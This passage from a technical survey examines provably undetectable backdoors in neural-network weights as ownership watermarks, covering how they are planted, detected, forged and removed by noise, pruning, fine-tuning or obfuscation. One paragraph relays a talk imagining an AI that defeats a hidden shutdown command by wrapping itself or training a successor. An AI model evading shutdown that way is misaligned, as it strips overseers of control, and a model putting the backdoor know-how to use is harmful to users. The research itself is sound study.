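| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.3 |

According to the proof, an attacker must solve a CLWE problem whose dimension equals the number of non-zero entries. With c = 3, the image has a million values but the CLWE problem has only 100 dimensions. The theorem gives no estimate of how long an attack would take at this size.

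Two attacks by Bruna and colleagues give some idea of which parameters are safe. If γ is well below √n, the layers slightly change the variance in the secret direction, and an attacker can detect this with a number of samples that grows like exp(γ²). A key of length 20 in 100 dimensions is safe from that attack because the change in variance is far too small to measure. The other attack uses lattice reduction, a standard method for finding short vectors, to recover the secret direction in polynomial time. It works when the error e is zero or exponentially small in n.

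The key may be vulnerable to lattice reduction. To ensure that every label changes, Goldwasser and colleagues set b above 10, which for d = 1,000,000 puts each product within 10⁻⁶⁰ of a half-integer. By a rough estimate, lattice reduction could easily solve a 100-dimensional problem with an error that small. The attacker would first have to find the 100 positions among a million, which may be very hard, but the proof does not rely on that difficulty. Rounding the weights to about seven digits would also help hide the key, because it would increase the error in the products to roughly 10⁻⁶, and the labels would still change. An owner would therefore have to choose the dimension and the error by studying the best known attacks, as cryptographers do for encryption schemes.

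A larger dimension makes the trigger more conspicuous. With c = 3, the key's entries typically have size 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding 2 to a pixel takes it out of range, and a server that clips its inputs would damage the trigger.

### ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their ReLU backdoor in an appendix, with a proof sketch, to show that the approach is general. The honest trainer again draws rows g from the standard normal distribution. Each feature of an input x is ⟨g, x⟩ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network outputs +1 if the average of its features exceeds a threshold τ and −1 otherwise, and τ is the only trained parameter.

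This is a very weak classifier, because a wide network of this kind measures little except the length of its input. Each ⟨g, x⟩ is a normal random number whose standard deviation is the length of x, so the average of its positive part is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, times that length. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that relying on a single threshold severely limits what the network can learn, and that the construction's practical usefulness has not been verified.

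To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector v of length 1 with only k non-zero entries, and draws the rows from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), a normal distribution with variance 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The trainer can do this by drawing an ordinary row and adding √θ · s · v, where s is another standard normal number.

The key holder activates the backdoor with x′ = x + λv, where λ is greater than 1/θ. For a typical input of length 1, this raises the variance of the product from 1 for ⟨g, x⟩ to about 1 + λ²(1 + θ) for ⟨g, x′⟩ = ⟨g, x⟩ + λ⟨g, v⟩. Since a ReLU discards negative values, the larger variance raises the average output above the threshold. The backdoor can only change the classification from −1 to +1.

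However, most of this rise comes from the trigger's length, not from the backdoor. If θ is 0.1 and λ is 10, the trigger makes the input ten times longer. In the marked network, the average feature then rises from 0.40 to 0.40 × √111, or about 4.2. In an unmarked network, where θ is zero, the same trigger raises it to 0.40 × √101, or about 4.0. Both values are far above any sensible threshold, and anyone could do the same by adding some other vector of length 10.

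### How well sparse PCA hides the key

Telling the altered rows from ordinary ones is the detection version of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). In 2019, Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler linked its difficulty to the planted clique problem, which concerns random graphs on n nodes where each pair is connected with probability 1/2. The task is to tell whether someone has chosen k nodes and connected them all to one another. In a graph with a million nodes, the largest group that is fully connected by chance has at most about 40 members, so an exhaustive search would reveal a planted group of several hundred. Yet nobody knows an efficient way to detect one when k is well below √n, which here is 1,000. Unlike the lattice assumption, the assumption that this problem is hard concerns typical instances rather than the hardest ones.

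θ needs to be chosen carefully, because the range that Goldwasser and colleagues allow is too broad. They state their result for keys with fewer than about √d non-zero entries, about as many features as coordinates, and any bounded θ. Suppose d and m are both 1,000,000, k is 100 and θ is 1. At each of the key's 100 positions, the weights have variance 1.01 instead of 1. An observer who estimates the variance at one position from a million rows has a standard error of about 0.0014, so the variance at the key's positions is about seven standard errors above normal. Among a million ordinary positions, the largest chance deviation is about five standard errors, so the observer can find nearly all of the key's positions with this simple method.

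*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case by stating the assumption only for θ much smaller than k√(log d / t), where t is the number of rows. In the example, θ must be well below 0.37 for a key with 100 entries and well below 3.7 for one with 1,000.

The backdoor leaves a slight statistical trace even when the observer cannot find the key. Eggen and colleagues point out that the observer's advantage over guessing tends to zero, but too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, as the usual definition of undetectability requires. The extra variance makes every row slightly longer on average, so the observer can add up the squares of all the weights and guess "backdoored" if the total is high. With a million rows, a million coordinates and θ = 0.1, this test has an advantage of about 3 percentage points. The advantage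 rises to about 28 points with θ = 1, so θ must also shrink as the network grows.

With an advantage of 3 points, a thief with one stolen model would be right only slightly more often than by guessing. The advantage matters more if an owner marks every model they release, because an observer could combine the evidence from a thousand of them. The cosine construction does not have this weakness, since its proof shows that the advantage is negligible.

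Both constructions depend on knowing exactly how the weights of a first layer without a backdoor are distributed. As Choudhary and colleagues explain, this distribution is not known for pre-trained networks, so later work that applies sparse PCA to trained image classifiers had to define a new standard of comparison.

### What a changed label proves

An owner who wants to use the cosine backdoor as a watermark might add the key to a photograph and show that the suspect model changes its answer. This would prove very little, because people without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the owner can make with it. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of a backdoor by comparing what the key holder can do with what anyone else can do efficiently, so a strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. They report that the cosine backdoor's strength is less than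 1 and credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

Adding 1 to a single coordinate of the input shifts the angle of each feature by 2π times one of that feature's weights, which is a standard normal number. Shifts of that size should scramble the features almost completely, so the new score should be practically unrelated to the old one and the label should change about half the time. A few attempts should be enough to change the label. The owner's trigger changes the input far more, altering 100 coordinates and moving it a distance of 20.

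Better parameters cannot fix this. The hardness proof applies only if the key has a length of at least 2√n, and keys much shorter than √n are vulnerable to the variance attack. A key long enough to stay hidden is therefore longer than the changes anyone can find by trial and error, since a change of length 1 is enough to scramble the features.

A better test would use one fixed vector on many inputs. As in the signature test, the owner would commit to the key in advance and a judge would pick 20 ordinary inputs. Adding the key changes all 20 labels in a marked network. In an unmarked network, a vector chosen in advance would change each label about half the time, so passing by chance is as unlikely as before. The judge can also add the key twice, which restores the original label. For example, a feature with product 7.5 shifts by 30π, or 15 full turns. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present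 a variant in which the products are whole numbers, so adding the key once leaves every feature unchanged. The owner could then show that pairs of distant inputs receive identical scores.

Such a test needs only black-box access, and undetectability gives it some protection against forgery. If a thief had an efficient method for finding another vector that changes all the labels of a marked network, the method would have to work about as well on honest networks, because otherwise it would detect the mark. So the test is forgeable only if someone can efficiently find such vectors for honest networks too. The proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether this is possible.

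In the ReLU network, changed labels are even weaker evidence, since almost any long vector changes them. An owner could learn more from a service that reports the average activation. In the earlier example, a marked network gives about 4.2 and an unmarked one 4.0. With a million features, chance would shift the average by less than 0.02, so the owner could tell the two networks apart.

In both constructions, testing for the watermark reveals the key, because the trigger is the same vector every time. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the vector. A thief who logs only the triggered inputs can estimate the vector by comparing their average with that of ordinary inputs. After one dispute, the thief can recognise later tests or activate the backdoor on any input. The signature backdoor avoids this because each trigger depends on its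 input.

### Showing the key to a judge

The owner could instead reveal the key and let a judge compare it with the weights. For the cosine network, the judge computes the key's inner product with every row and checks whether each product is close to a half-integer. In an unmarked network, only about 2 percent of rows would have a product within 0.01 of a half-integer. The chance that 1,000 rows would all pass is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰.

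The judge must limit what counts as a key, because a claimant who has studied the weights may be able to construct a false one. If the network has no more rows than the key has free entries, the claimant can solve linear equations to find a key that makes every product exactly 1/2. The judge must also limit the key's length, because for almost any set of rows, some enormously long vector brings all the products close to half-integers. If the key may have at most 100 non-zero entries and a length of at most 20, and the network has many thousands of rows, an honest network will almost certainly contain no valid key.

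This makes the evidence much stronger than a changed label. If a thief could efficiently find a valid key in a marked network, the same search would distinguish marked networks from honest ones, because it would fail on every honest network. That would contradict the theorem, so under the lattice assumption nobody can efficiently forge the key from the weights alone. Like undetectability, this guarantee is asymptotic, and it may provide little security in 100 dimensions.

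For the ReLU network, the judge would check that the rows have variance close to 1 + θ along v. The dated commitment is essential because a claimant could otherwise choose v after seeing the weights. Given a million rows of an honest network, a claimant can take any 1,000 coordinates and compute the direction in which the weights vary most. The variance in that direction will be about 1.06 by chance alone, which is close to the 1.1 of a network marked with θ = 0.1, and a more careful choice of coordinates would raise it further. If the owner fixed v in advance, a variance of 1.1 would lie about 70 standard errors from the value expected for an honest network.

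For either check, the judge needs the weights of the suspect model's first layer. A thief who only sells the model's answers will not publish those weights, but a court might order the thief to hand them over. The owner could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a valid key exists for the weights without revealing the key. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest such a proof as a way to reuse the key in their later construction, whose backdoor is statistically undetectable.

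The key identifies the source of the random numbers. Someone who supplied the first layer, or the software that generated it, could pass the judge's check without having collected any data or trained the output layer. An owner who relies on this mark would therefore have to generate the random weights themselves. If a company took the weights from someone else's software, the software's author could hold a valid key to the company's model.

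## Whether an undetectable backdoor survives fine-tuning and deliberate removal (2022)

A thief who has a network's weights can change them before using the copy, and this may destroy a backdoor that serves as a watermark even if the thief isn't targeting it. Backdoors hidden in random weights look like good candidates for unremovable watermarks because a thief who cannot tell a marked network from a clean one cannot target the mark.

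### What undetectability rules out

Let R be any efficient method of altering a network, such as fine-tuning it or adding noise to its weights. Suppose the thief applies R to a marked network and someone else applies it to an honestly trained one. If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, no efficient observer without the key can tell the two results apart. Otherwise the observer could detect the backdoor in any suspect network by applying R to it and examining the result.

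Because the watermark is undetectable, no removal method can depend on finding it. A method that acted only when it found a watermark would act just as often on clean networks. A thief also cannot learn whether a stolen network ever had a watermark.

However, undetectability applies only to observers who lack the key, and the owner's test uses the key. The two altered networks may look alike to those observers because the mark is still hidden in one of them, or because R has erased it.

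Undetectability gives the thief some help. Anyone with test data can measure accuracy, so a removal method that keeps honest networks accurate must also keep marked ones accurate, or the difference would reveal the mark. The thief can check the method's effect on accuracy using their own networks. A thief who knows the marking procedure can also plant marks with their own keys, apply R and count how many survive. The owner's mark should survive about as often, since the owner drew the key in the same way. A serious claim of unremovability has to allow for such a thief. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes the requirement as protection against an adversary "with full knowledge of the watermark generation process".

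Removal counts only if the model stays useful, since Adi and colleagues note that setting every weight to zero would remove any watermark. In *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Alam and Saalmann (2026) also require a defence against backdoors to use far fewer resources than training a new model. They compare such defences to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that cleaning a model without first checking for a backdoor works for some tasks.

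### Two blind changes to a cosine network

The simplest way to remove the backdoor is to repeat the honest training procedure. A thief discards the random first layer of a stolen cosine network, draws new rows and phases, and trains a new output layer. The new network is as accurate as any other honestly trained one, and its rows are unrelated to the owner's key. This takes as much work as training a cosine network from scratch, except that the stolen network can label the examples.

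Adding noise takes much less work. Suppose that the inputs have length 1 and the key has length 20, as in the earlier example with 100 non-zero entries. The thief adds normal random noise to every first-layer weight, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a twentieth of the weight's typical size. This changes an ordinary input's product with each row by about 0.05, or a twentieth of a full turn of the cosine. On average, the features keep about 95 percent of their old values, from the formula exp(−2π² × 0.05²).

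The key is 20 times longer than the input, so its product with each row changes by about 1. These products were all close to half-integers before, but their fractional parts are now spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Adding the key to an input therefore scrambles the features instead of reversing them, and the label changes about half the time, as it would in an unmarked network. A judge who compares the key with the rows also finds no evidence of the watermark. The thief needs no data to do this, though retraining the output layer could recover some of the lost accuracy.

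A judge who can see the weights could still detect the theft despite the noise, because every row would closely match a row of the owner's original, but this comparison would also work without a backdoor.

The same noise hardly affects the ReLU backdoor. With θ = 0.1, it raises the variance of the rows from 1.1 to 1.1025 along the secret direction and from 1 to 1.0025 in the others, so the difference that the judge looks for is unchanged. Both constructions hide their keys in random weights, but only the ReLU mark survives. A proof of undetectability does not show whether a mark will survive a blind change, because that depends on how the key relates to the weights.

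### Persistence to gradient descent

Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result about whether a backdoor survives when a client trains the delivered network further. The gradient lists how fast a loss, such as the error on a set of examples, changes as each weight changes. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. For a loss ℓ, a network with weights w is persistent if ∇ℓ(w) = 0. The first step then leaves the weights unchanged, and so does every later step.

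In the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the gradient is zero because the network is on a plateau, where small changes to the weights make no difference to its output. They describe such weights as locally optimal, but a zero gradient alone does not show that weights are optimal.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" argues informally that most natural versions of the signature backdoor are persistent. Suppose the verifier makes 100 checks, each returning 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Its last unit is a ReLU that adds up the results and subtracts 99.5, so it is active only if all 100 checks pass. An unsigned input might pass 50 checks, which gives −49.5, and even one that passed 99 would give −0.5. The ReLU returns zero in both cases, and still does after a tiny change to any weight. The earlier parts of the verifier affect the output only through this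 unit, so they receive no gradient either.

Meanwhile, the original classifier learns normally from the new examples. Fine-tuning wears away trigger-set marks because, as Ngo and colleagues explain, it modifies the parameters in which they are embedded. The verifier has its own weights, which ordinary examples do not train.

This protection depends on the thief's training data. If the thief logs the signed inputs from an ownership test and adds them to that data with their ordinary labels, the last unit becomes active and receives a gradient. Training can then remove the verifier's influence on the network's output. Non-replicability does not prevent this, because the thief reuses old signatures rather than forging new ones.

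Weight decay can disable the verifier without any signed inputs. This common training technique shrinks weights slightly at every step, whatever the examples, and programmers often exempt constants such as the 99.5. Once the last unit's 100 weights have shrunk from 1 to below 0.995, their sum can no longer exceed 99.5, so the verifier can no longer accept any input. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.0005, this takes about 1,000 steps. An owner could make the verifier more resistant to decay by combining the checks two at a time, since a unit that adds two results and subtracts 1.5 works until its weights have shrunk by a quarter.

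### Three copies and a vote

Goldwasser and colleagues then prove a more general theorem, which applies to networks with or without a backdoor. They show how to convert any network N of depth d into a network N′ of depth d + 1 that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. N′ is only a constant factor larger than N, and building it takes time proportional to N's size.

The construction runs three copies of N on the same input. A new output unit takes a majority vote by adding the three answers, each 0 or 1, and returning 1 if the total is at least 1.5. The proof covers a change to any one weight.

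- If the weight belongs to one of the copies, only that copy's answer can change. The other two still agree, so the vote comes out the same.
- If the weight belongs to the voting unit, the copies are intact and give three identical answers. The total is 0 or 3, so the threshold can be anywhere between those values. One of the three coefficients can also fall from 1 to almost −0.5, because the other two still contribute 2.

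A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output unchanged, so every entry of the gradient is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the result is numerically robust, since the output stays the same when any one weight changes by less than 1.5. Rounding errors in computing the gradient should therefore do no harm.

As a small example, let N be a single unit that returns 1 if 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ is at least 1. On the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.1, so N returns 1. The table shows what N′ returns on this input after various changes.

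| Change to N′ | Answers of the three copies | Total in the vote | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 becomes 0.4 in one copy | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One voting coefficient becomes −0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Voting threshold becomes 2.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 becomes 0.4 in two copies | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

### How far the theorem reaches

The last row of the table shows that the vote does not protect against changes to two copies at once. The theorem doesn't require this protection, because each entry of the gradient describes a change to one weight while all the others stay fixed. But a thief can change many weights together, by adding noise or by pruning (deleting weights or units).

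The theorem also concerns networks that gradient descent could not train anyway. A tiny change to a threshold unit's weights does not change its output unless its sum is exactly at the threshold. In the example, N already has a zero gradient on the input (1, 1) without any copies, since 1.1 is above 1. The vote adds protection against exact ties and against larger changes to a single weight.

The thief can replace the thresholds with smooth curves, as people do when they train such a network. Suppose that each threshold in N′ becomes a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−10t)), where t is the sum minus the threshold. On the input (1, 1), the derivative of the output with respect to the weight 0.6 is then about 0.019 in every copy. Because the copies are identical, gradient descent changes all three in the same way. Their outputs always match, so the vote has nothing to correct. After training,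 the thief can put the thresholds back.

An easier attack is to keep one copy and discard the other two along with the vote. This leaves N, which computes the same function with about a third of the weights. Three identical blocks are also easy to spot, so the construction isn't white-box undetectable unless the honest training procedure makes three copies too.

Zero gradients are also a disadvantage for an honest owner, because training would have no effect if a customer tried to adapt N′ to new data. The verifier is more useful here because it stays fixed while the classifier around it learns.

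The verifier's last unit is inactive on every clean input, which protects the verifier from gradient descent but exposes it to pruning. *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (van Harskamp, 2025), a master's thesis that puts the 2022 constructions into code, describes a common blind defence called fine-pruning. It removes the neurons that clean inputs do not use, then retrains the network briefly at a low learning rate. The verifier's last unit would be among the first removed, even if the thief never noticed the verifier.

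### The question left open for random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that either the cosine or the ReLU backdoor is persistent. As future work, they suggest a backdoor planted in a network's random starting weights that would survive training.

The cosine backdoor survives to a limited extent. A thief cannot remove it by retraining the output layer, even to separate two entirely different classes, because the key works with any output weights that keep the scores far enough from zero.

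A thief might also train the first layer, which the honest procedure never does. The gradient for each row of weights is a multiple of the input, so a training step on an input x changes the row's inner product with the key by a multiple of ⟨x, key⟩. If the key is nonzero only in coordinates that are always zero in the thief's data, such as the pixels of a blank border around every picture, then ⟨x, key⟩ is zero and these steps don't change the product.

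For other data, a rough estimate suggests the effect is small in a wide network. With a million features, output weights of about 0.001 each, and an input of length 1, a step large enough to change that input's score by 1 moves each row by at most about 0.0003. Even if the input pointed along a key of length 20, the row's product with the key would change by only about 0.006. An input spread evenly over a million coordinates would typically change it by less than 0.00001. The features stop reversing when the products are off by about 0.25, so removing the mark would take very many steps in the same direction. If this estimate is right, the cosine mark is nearly persistent in wide networks, even though a little random noise erases it.

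*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) shows how the backdoor weakens as the products move away from half-integers. The main test used 64 input coordinates, a key with 10 non-zero entries and 1,200 features. When the products could differ from half-integers by up to about 0.1, the key changed between 83 and 87 percent of labels. When they could differ by at most 0.001, it changed 99.8 percent. A random false key changed about 49 percent in both cases.

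These figures come from errors that were present when the experimenters built the network, and further training might cause a different pattern of errors. Collins and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives further training. In September 2026 they still listed this as future work that they think needs more experiments but no new theory. The networks were also tiny and only about 69 percent accurate, with or without the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues, who later measured how a different sparse backdoor withstands pruning and noise, point out that the 2022 constructions were published without tests on any real architecture.

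### Who has claimed unremovability

Goldwasser and colleagues claim that their signature backdoor is persistent, but they do not call any of their backdoors unremovable. OpenAI Forum's summary of a talk by Goldwasser lists retraining as a possible way to remove hidden vulnerabilities. In *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning*, co-author Zamir compares a possible defence to antibacterial gel, because it might clean a model without anyone having to detect whether the model needed it.

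Van Harskamp's thesis makes a stronger claim, calling provably undetectable backdoors a way to "permanently counter" strategies for detecting and removing them. It then concedes that backdoors can still be removed without being detected in some cases, and proposes either sturdier backdoors, which are easier to detect, or the zero-gradient trick.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra call their signature watermark "provably robust" and say that fine-tuning does not degrade it because it is independent of the model's parameters. But their proofs assume an adversary with black-box access, who cannot change the network. In their watermarking scenario, the thief gets the model through malware or an insider, and would presumably have the weights and the verifier.

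The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the idea that an undetectable backdoor must also be unremovable. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, he imagines developers hiding a shutdown command in an AI system's weights. The system could defeat the command without finding it by wrapping itself in code that overwrites any response resembling a shutdown. It could also train a second system that has the same goals but lacks the command. Neither method changes the original weights, so both could work even if no change to those weights could remove the command.

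Aaronson leaves the definition of "unremovable" as a research problem. He suggests that it might mean a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up more of its capabilities than it is willing to lose. For a stolen network, the corresponding measure is how much accuracy the thief must give up, and how much data and computing the thief must use, to remove the backdoor. Neither undetectability nor a zero gradient sets a minimum for these amounts.

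## Obfuscated networks and marks in language model weights (from 2024)

The 2022 constructions gave an owner either a signature verifier that anyone with the weights can find, or a hidden key that works only in small random-feature networks. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) hide a signature verifier in any kind of network by rewriting the whole network so that nobody can follow its workings. Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, use no trigger and prove a lower limit on how much a thief must alter a language model to erase its mark.

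### From network to circuit and back

Indistinguishability obfuscation works on Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates acting on bits. Neural networks work on real numbers, so Kalavasis and colleagues convert between the two. Their honest training procedure has four steps.

1. The trainer trains a network f by any method. Its inputs and its output are numbers between 0 and 1.
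2. The trainer converts f into a circuit that reads the first k binary digits of each input coordinate.
3. The trainer obfuscates the circuit.
4. The trainer converts the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network and releases it.

The conversions introduce small errors. The theorem requires f to be L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input coordinate. Ignoring all digits after the k-th therefore changes the output by at most L/2ᵏ. If L is 100 and k is 20, this bound is about 0.0001.

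Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. They compare this to how Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source code.

A trainer who wants a backdoor adds a branch to the circuit between steps 2 and 3. The branch splits every coordinate into high-order digits, which carry the content, and low-order digits, which can hold a trigger. A trigger consists of a secret seed and a digital signature of the high-order digits. If both are correct, the network outputs a value the trainer chose in advance. Otherwise it outputs the same value as f.

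The changes to the input can be very small. In a CIFAR-10 image, a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 640 colour values, changing each value by at most one step out of 255.

### Why obfuscation alone is not enough

Obfuscation alone cannot hide a signature verifier because, as Goldwasser and colleagues explained, the verifier changes the function that the network computes. The trainer needs a branch that nobody can distinguish from a dead one, meaning a branch that no input can activate.

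Kalavasis and colleagues first consider locking the branch with a logical formula, so that the branch opens only for an assignment that satisfies the formula. Deciding whether a formula has such an assignment is hard in the worst case, but the trainer needs a way to generate formulas for which it is hard on average, and nobody knows whether one exists.

They use a pseudorandom generator instead, which is a function G that stretches a random seed to twice its length so that no efficient algorithm can tell the output from truly random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The branch stores one number and activates only if applying G to the seed in the input gives that number. The proof compares three circuits, shown here for 128-bit seeds.

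| Circuit | Number stored in the branch | Seeds that open it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | No branch | None |
| Dead branch | 256 random bits | None, except with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| Live branch | G(s*), for a secret seed s* | s* |

A random number almost certainly gives a dead branch because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers and G can output at most 2¹²⁸ of them. The honest circuit and the dead-branch circuit then compute the same function, so their obfuscated versions look alike. The dead-branch and live-branch circuits differ only in the stored number. Anyone who could tell their obfuscated versions apart could also tell G's output from random bits by building the circuit around the number in question, obfuscating it and checking which kind of circuit resulted. An observer's advantage in telling the honest network from the backdoored one is therefore at most the sum of two negligible amounts.

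The guarantee also requires circuits of equal size, so the honest procedure has to pad its circuit with idle gates to match the backdoored one. The published proof omits this step.

The seed provides undetectability, but every triggered input contains the same seed, so anyone who sees one could reuse it. The signature prevents this, as in the 2022 construction. The circuit of Kalavasis and colleagues contains only the public verification key and G(s*), so a readable network would expose the branch but not the signing key or the seed. They nevertheless say that obfuscation is essential here too, because a readable network would reveal the signing key.

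### A second language model behind a password

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Kalavasis and colleagues call such a model backdoored if it behaves like an honest model f on ordinary prompts and like another model f̂ on prompts that carry a hidden code meeting a secret condition. They think of f̂ as malicious, but an owner could choose an f̂ whose output identifies who made the model.

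Text has no low-order digits to hide a code in, so the construction relies on an assumed steganographic function, a pair of procedures that hide a string of bits in a prompt and read it back. The paper's example uses a list of words with common misspellings, where a correct spelling stands for 0 and a misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with 128 listed words, and a spell-checker would erase the seed.

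The trainer converts both language models into circuits and joins them. The combined circuit reads the hidden code from the prompt, applies G and compares the result with the stored number. If they match, f̂ produces the answer, and otherwise f does. The trainer then obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network, as before. The same argument shows that the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

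The result is weaker than the one for classifiers in two ways. First, it depends on a steganographic function that Kalavasis and colleagues do not build. Their formal definition requires only that the code can be read back, so a function that replaced the whole prompt with gibberish would satisfy it. Second, the language model version has no signature, because a signature must cover a part of the input that the trigger leaves unchanged, and it is unclear which part of a sentence that would be. Every triggered prompt therefore carries the same seed, and a thief who knows the encoding can copy the seed from a single logged test. Kalavasis and colleagues leave a non-replicable version for later work.

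### What obfuscation costs the owner

The main limitation is that the standard of comparison is an honest network that has been through the same obfuscation, and companies do not release networks in this form. Choudhary and colleagues write that indistinguishability obfuscation "remains impractical", and Bogdanov and colleagues call it a "heavy cryptographic hammer". Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as "purely theoretical". They ask whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough, and whether the informal obfuscation methods that programmers already use could give a practical version.

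Even if obfuscation took little compute, it would defeat the purpose of publishing weights for others to adapt. People could not easily reuse parts of an obfuscated network for new tasks, which Kalavasis and colleagues count as an advantage.

As with the signature backdoor of 2022, a thief could also disable the classifier's mark by overwriting the part of each input that holds the trigger, which here is the low-order digits. The trigger is inconspicuous because it changes only these digits, and overwriting them hardly affects ordinary answers because the Lipschitz condition limits how much the output can depend on them.

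### Why training cannot teach a secret rule

Fine-tuning a language model on examples of a secret rule, such as "give this reply whenever the prompt contains a valid code", would be much easier. But Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this cannot work if the rule must have cryptographic strength.

Suppose a training procedure receives prompts labelled as triggers or non-triggers and returns a model that follows the labelling rule on new prompts. That procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule from examples. Anyone else with equally many labelled examples can run it and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. So training cannot install a rule that is too hard for others to learn.

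Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the backdoor worked, but an observer could reconstruct it, and both success rates rose with the number of examples. With the second kind, reconstructing the rule meant solving a lattice problem closely related to learning with errors, and neither the observer nor the backdoor did better than chance.

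The theorem assumes that the observer has labelled examples of the same kind as those used in training. A thief could collect some by logging an owner's tests, though perhaps not enough. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It means that an owner has to put a cryptographic key into the model by another route, such as the random numbers used in training or a direct edit to the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote a verifier into a language model's weights in 2024.

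### A random preference for some tokens

Christ and colleagues also edit the weights directly but add no verifier. The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. A bias is a constant that the layer adds to a token's score in every context. To mark the model, the owner draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key.

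The marked model then slightly prefers some tokens and avoids others. Suppose that four words are equally likely to come next.

| Word | Number in the key | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.6 | 25% | 44% |
| sea | 0.1 | 25% | 27% |
| lake | −0.3 | 25% | 18% |
| pond | −0.8 | 25% | 11% |

The average key number of the chosen word rises from −0.10 to 0.15. When the model chooses among many equally likely tokens, the average rises from 0 to about ε².

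The owner can test a text by adding up the key numbers of its tokens, counting each distinct token once. In unmarked text, the numbers should roughly cancel out. With ε = 0.5 and 100 distinct tokens, the total in a marked text would ideally be about 25, while chance alone gives a standard deviation of 5. Real text gives a weaker signal because the context often makes only a few tokens likely. If the owner has the suspect model's weights, they can use a stronger test, subtracting the original biases from the suspect ones and computing the inner product of the difference with Δ.

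### What the theorem assumes about the thief

Christ and colleagues define unremovability with a game much like the one Adi and colleagues used in 2018. To rule out a thief who trains a new model, they limit what the thief knows, whereas Adi and colleagues limited the thief's time.

They assume that, to a thief who has seen the marked biases, each token's original bias is normally distributed around its marked value with standard deviation ε. This amounts to assuming that the thief had no useful idea of the biases beforehand. They measure the loss of quality by the distance between the altered biases and the original ones. By the theorem, for a vocabulary of n tokens, a thief who stays within a distance of εn/√(log n) has only a negligible chance of defeating the weights test.

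The mark is hard to remove because it is a step of length about ε√n in a random direction that the thief does not know. To undo it, the thief must move back along that direction, but in n dimensions, almost none of a step in a guessed direction lies along the right one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the mark has length 224ε, while the limit in the theorem is about 13,000ε, nearly 60 times as long.

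The same geometry explains why this mark tolerates noise that would ruin the cosine backdoor of 2022. The test adds up 50,000 weak pieces of evidence whose random errors largely cancel out, so it does not depend on near-exact values.

However, distance is an imperfect measure of quality. Adding 100 to every bias changes none of the model's probabilities but moves the biases beyond the theorem's limit when ε is 0.5. The weights test as published would fail, because it checks that the suspect biases are close to the marked ones. An owner can fix this by subtracting the average difference between the two sets of biases before testing. The shift does not affect the text test.

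Another theorem covers detection from text. It assumes enough different tokens, a sufficiently free choice among them, and a thief who changes only the biases of the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a thief who succeeded by changing other weights could use those changes to find a successful change to the biases, but they leave a proof to future work.

The theorem remains true, but its assumption about the thief's knowledge fails for many current models. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that no prominent open architecture has biases in its last layer, and *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral as examples. The owner would have to add biases, and a thief who knew the original values were all zero could switch them off. The assumption also fails whenever the unmarked weights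 are already public.

### Tests on two OPT models

Christ and colleagues tested the mark on two open language models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. The models wrote stories, essays and computer code of up to 300 tokens, which the model Mistral-7B Instruct graded out of 100. Unmarked text scored 59.9 on average. In OPT-1.3B, the text test recognised at least 80 percent of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more. These figures exclude responses with fewer than 20 different tokens.

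To simulate a thief, they added further random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B, with a standard deviation of one, two or five times ε.

- With noise equal to ε, detection stayed above 80 percent for ε of at least 0.6.
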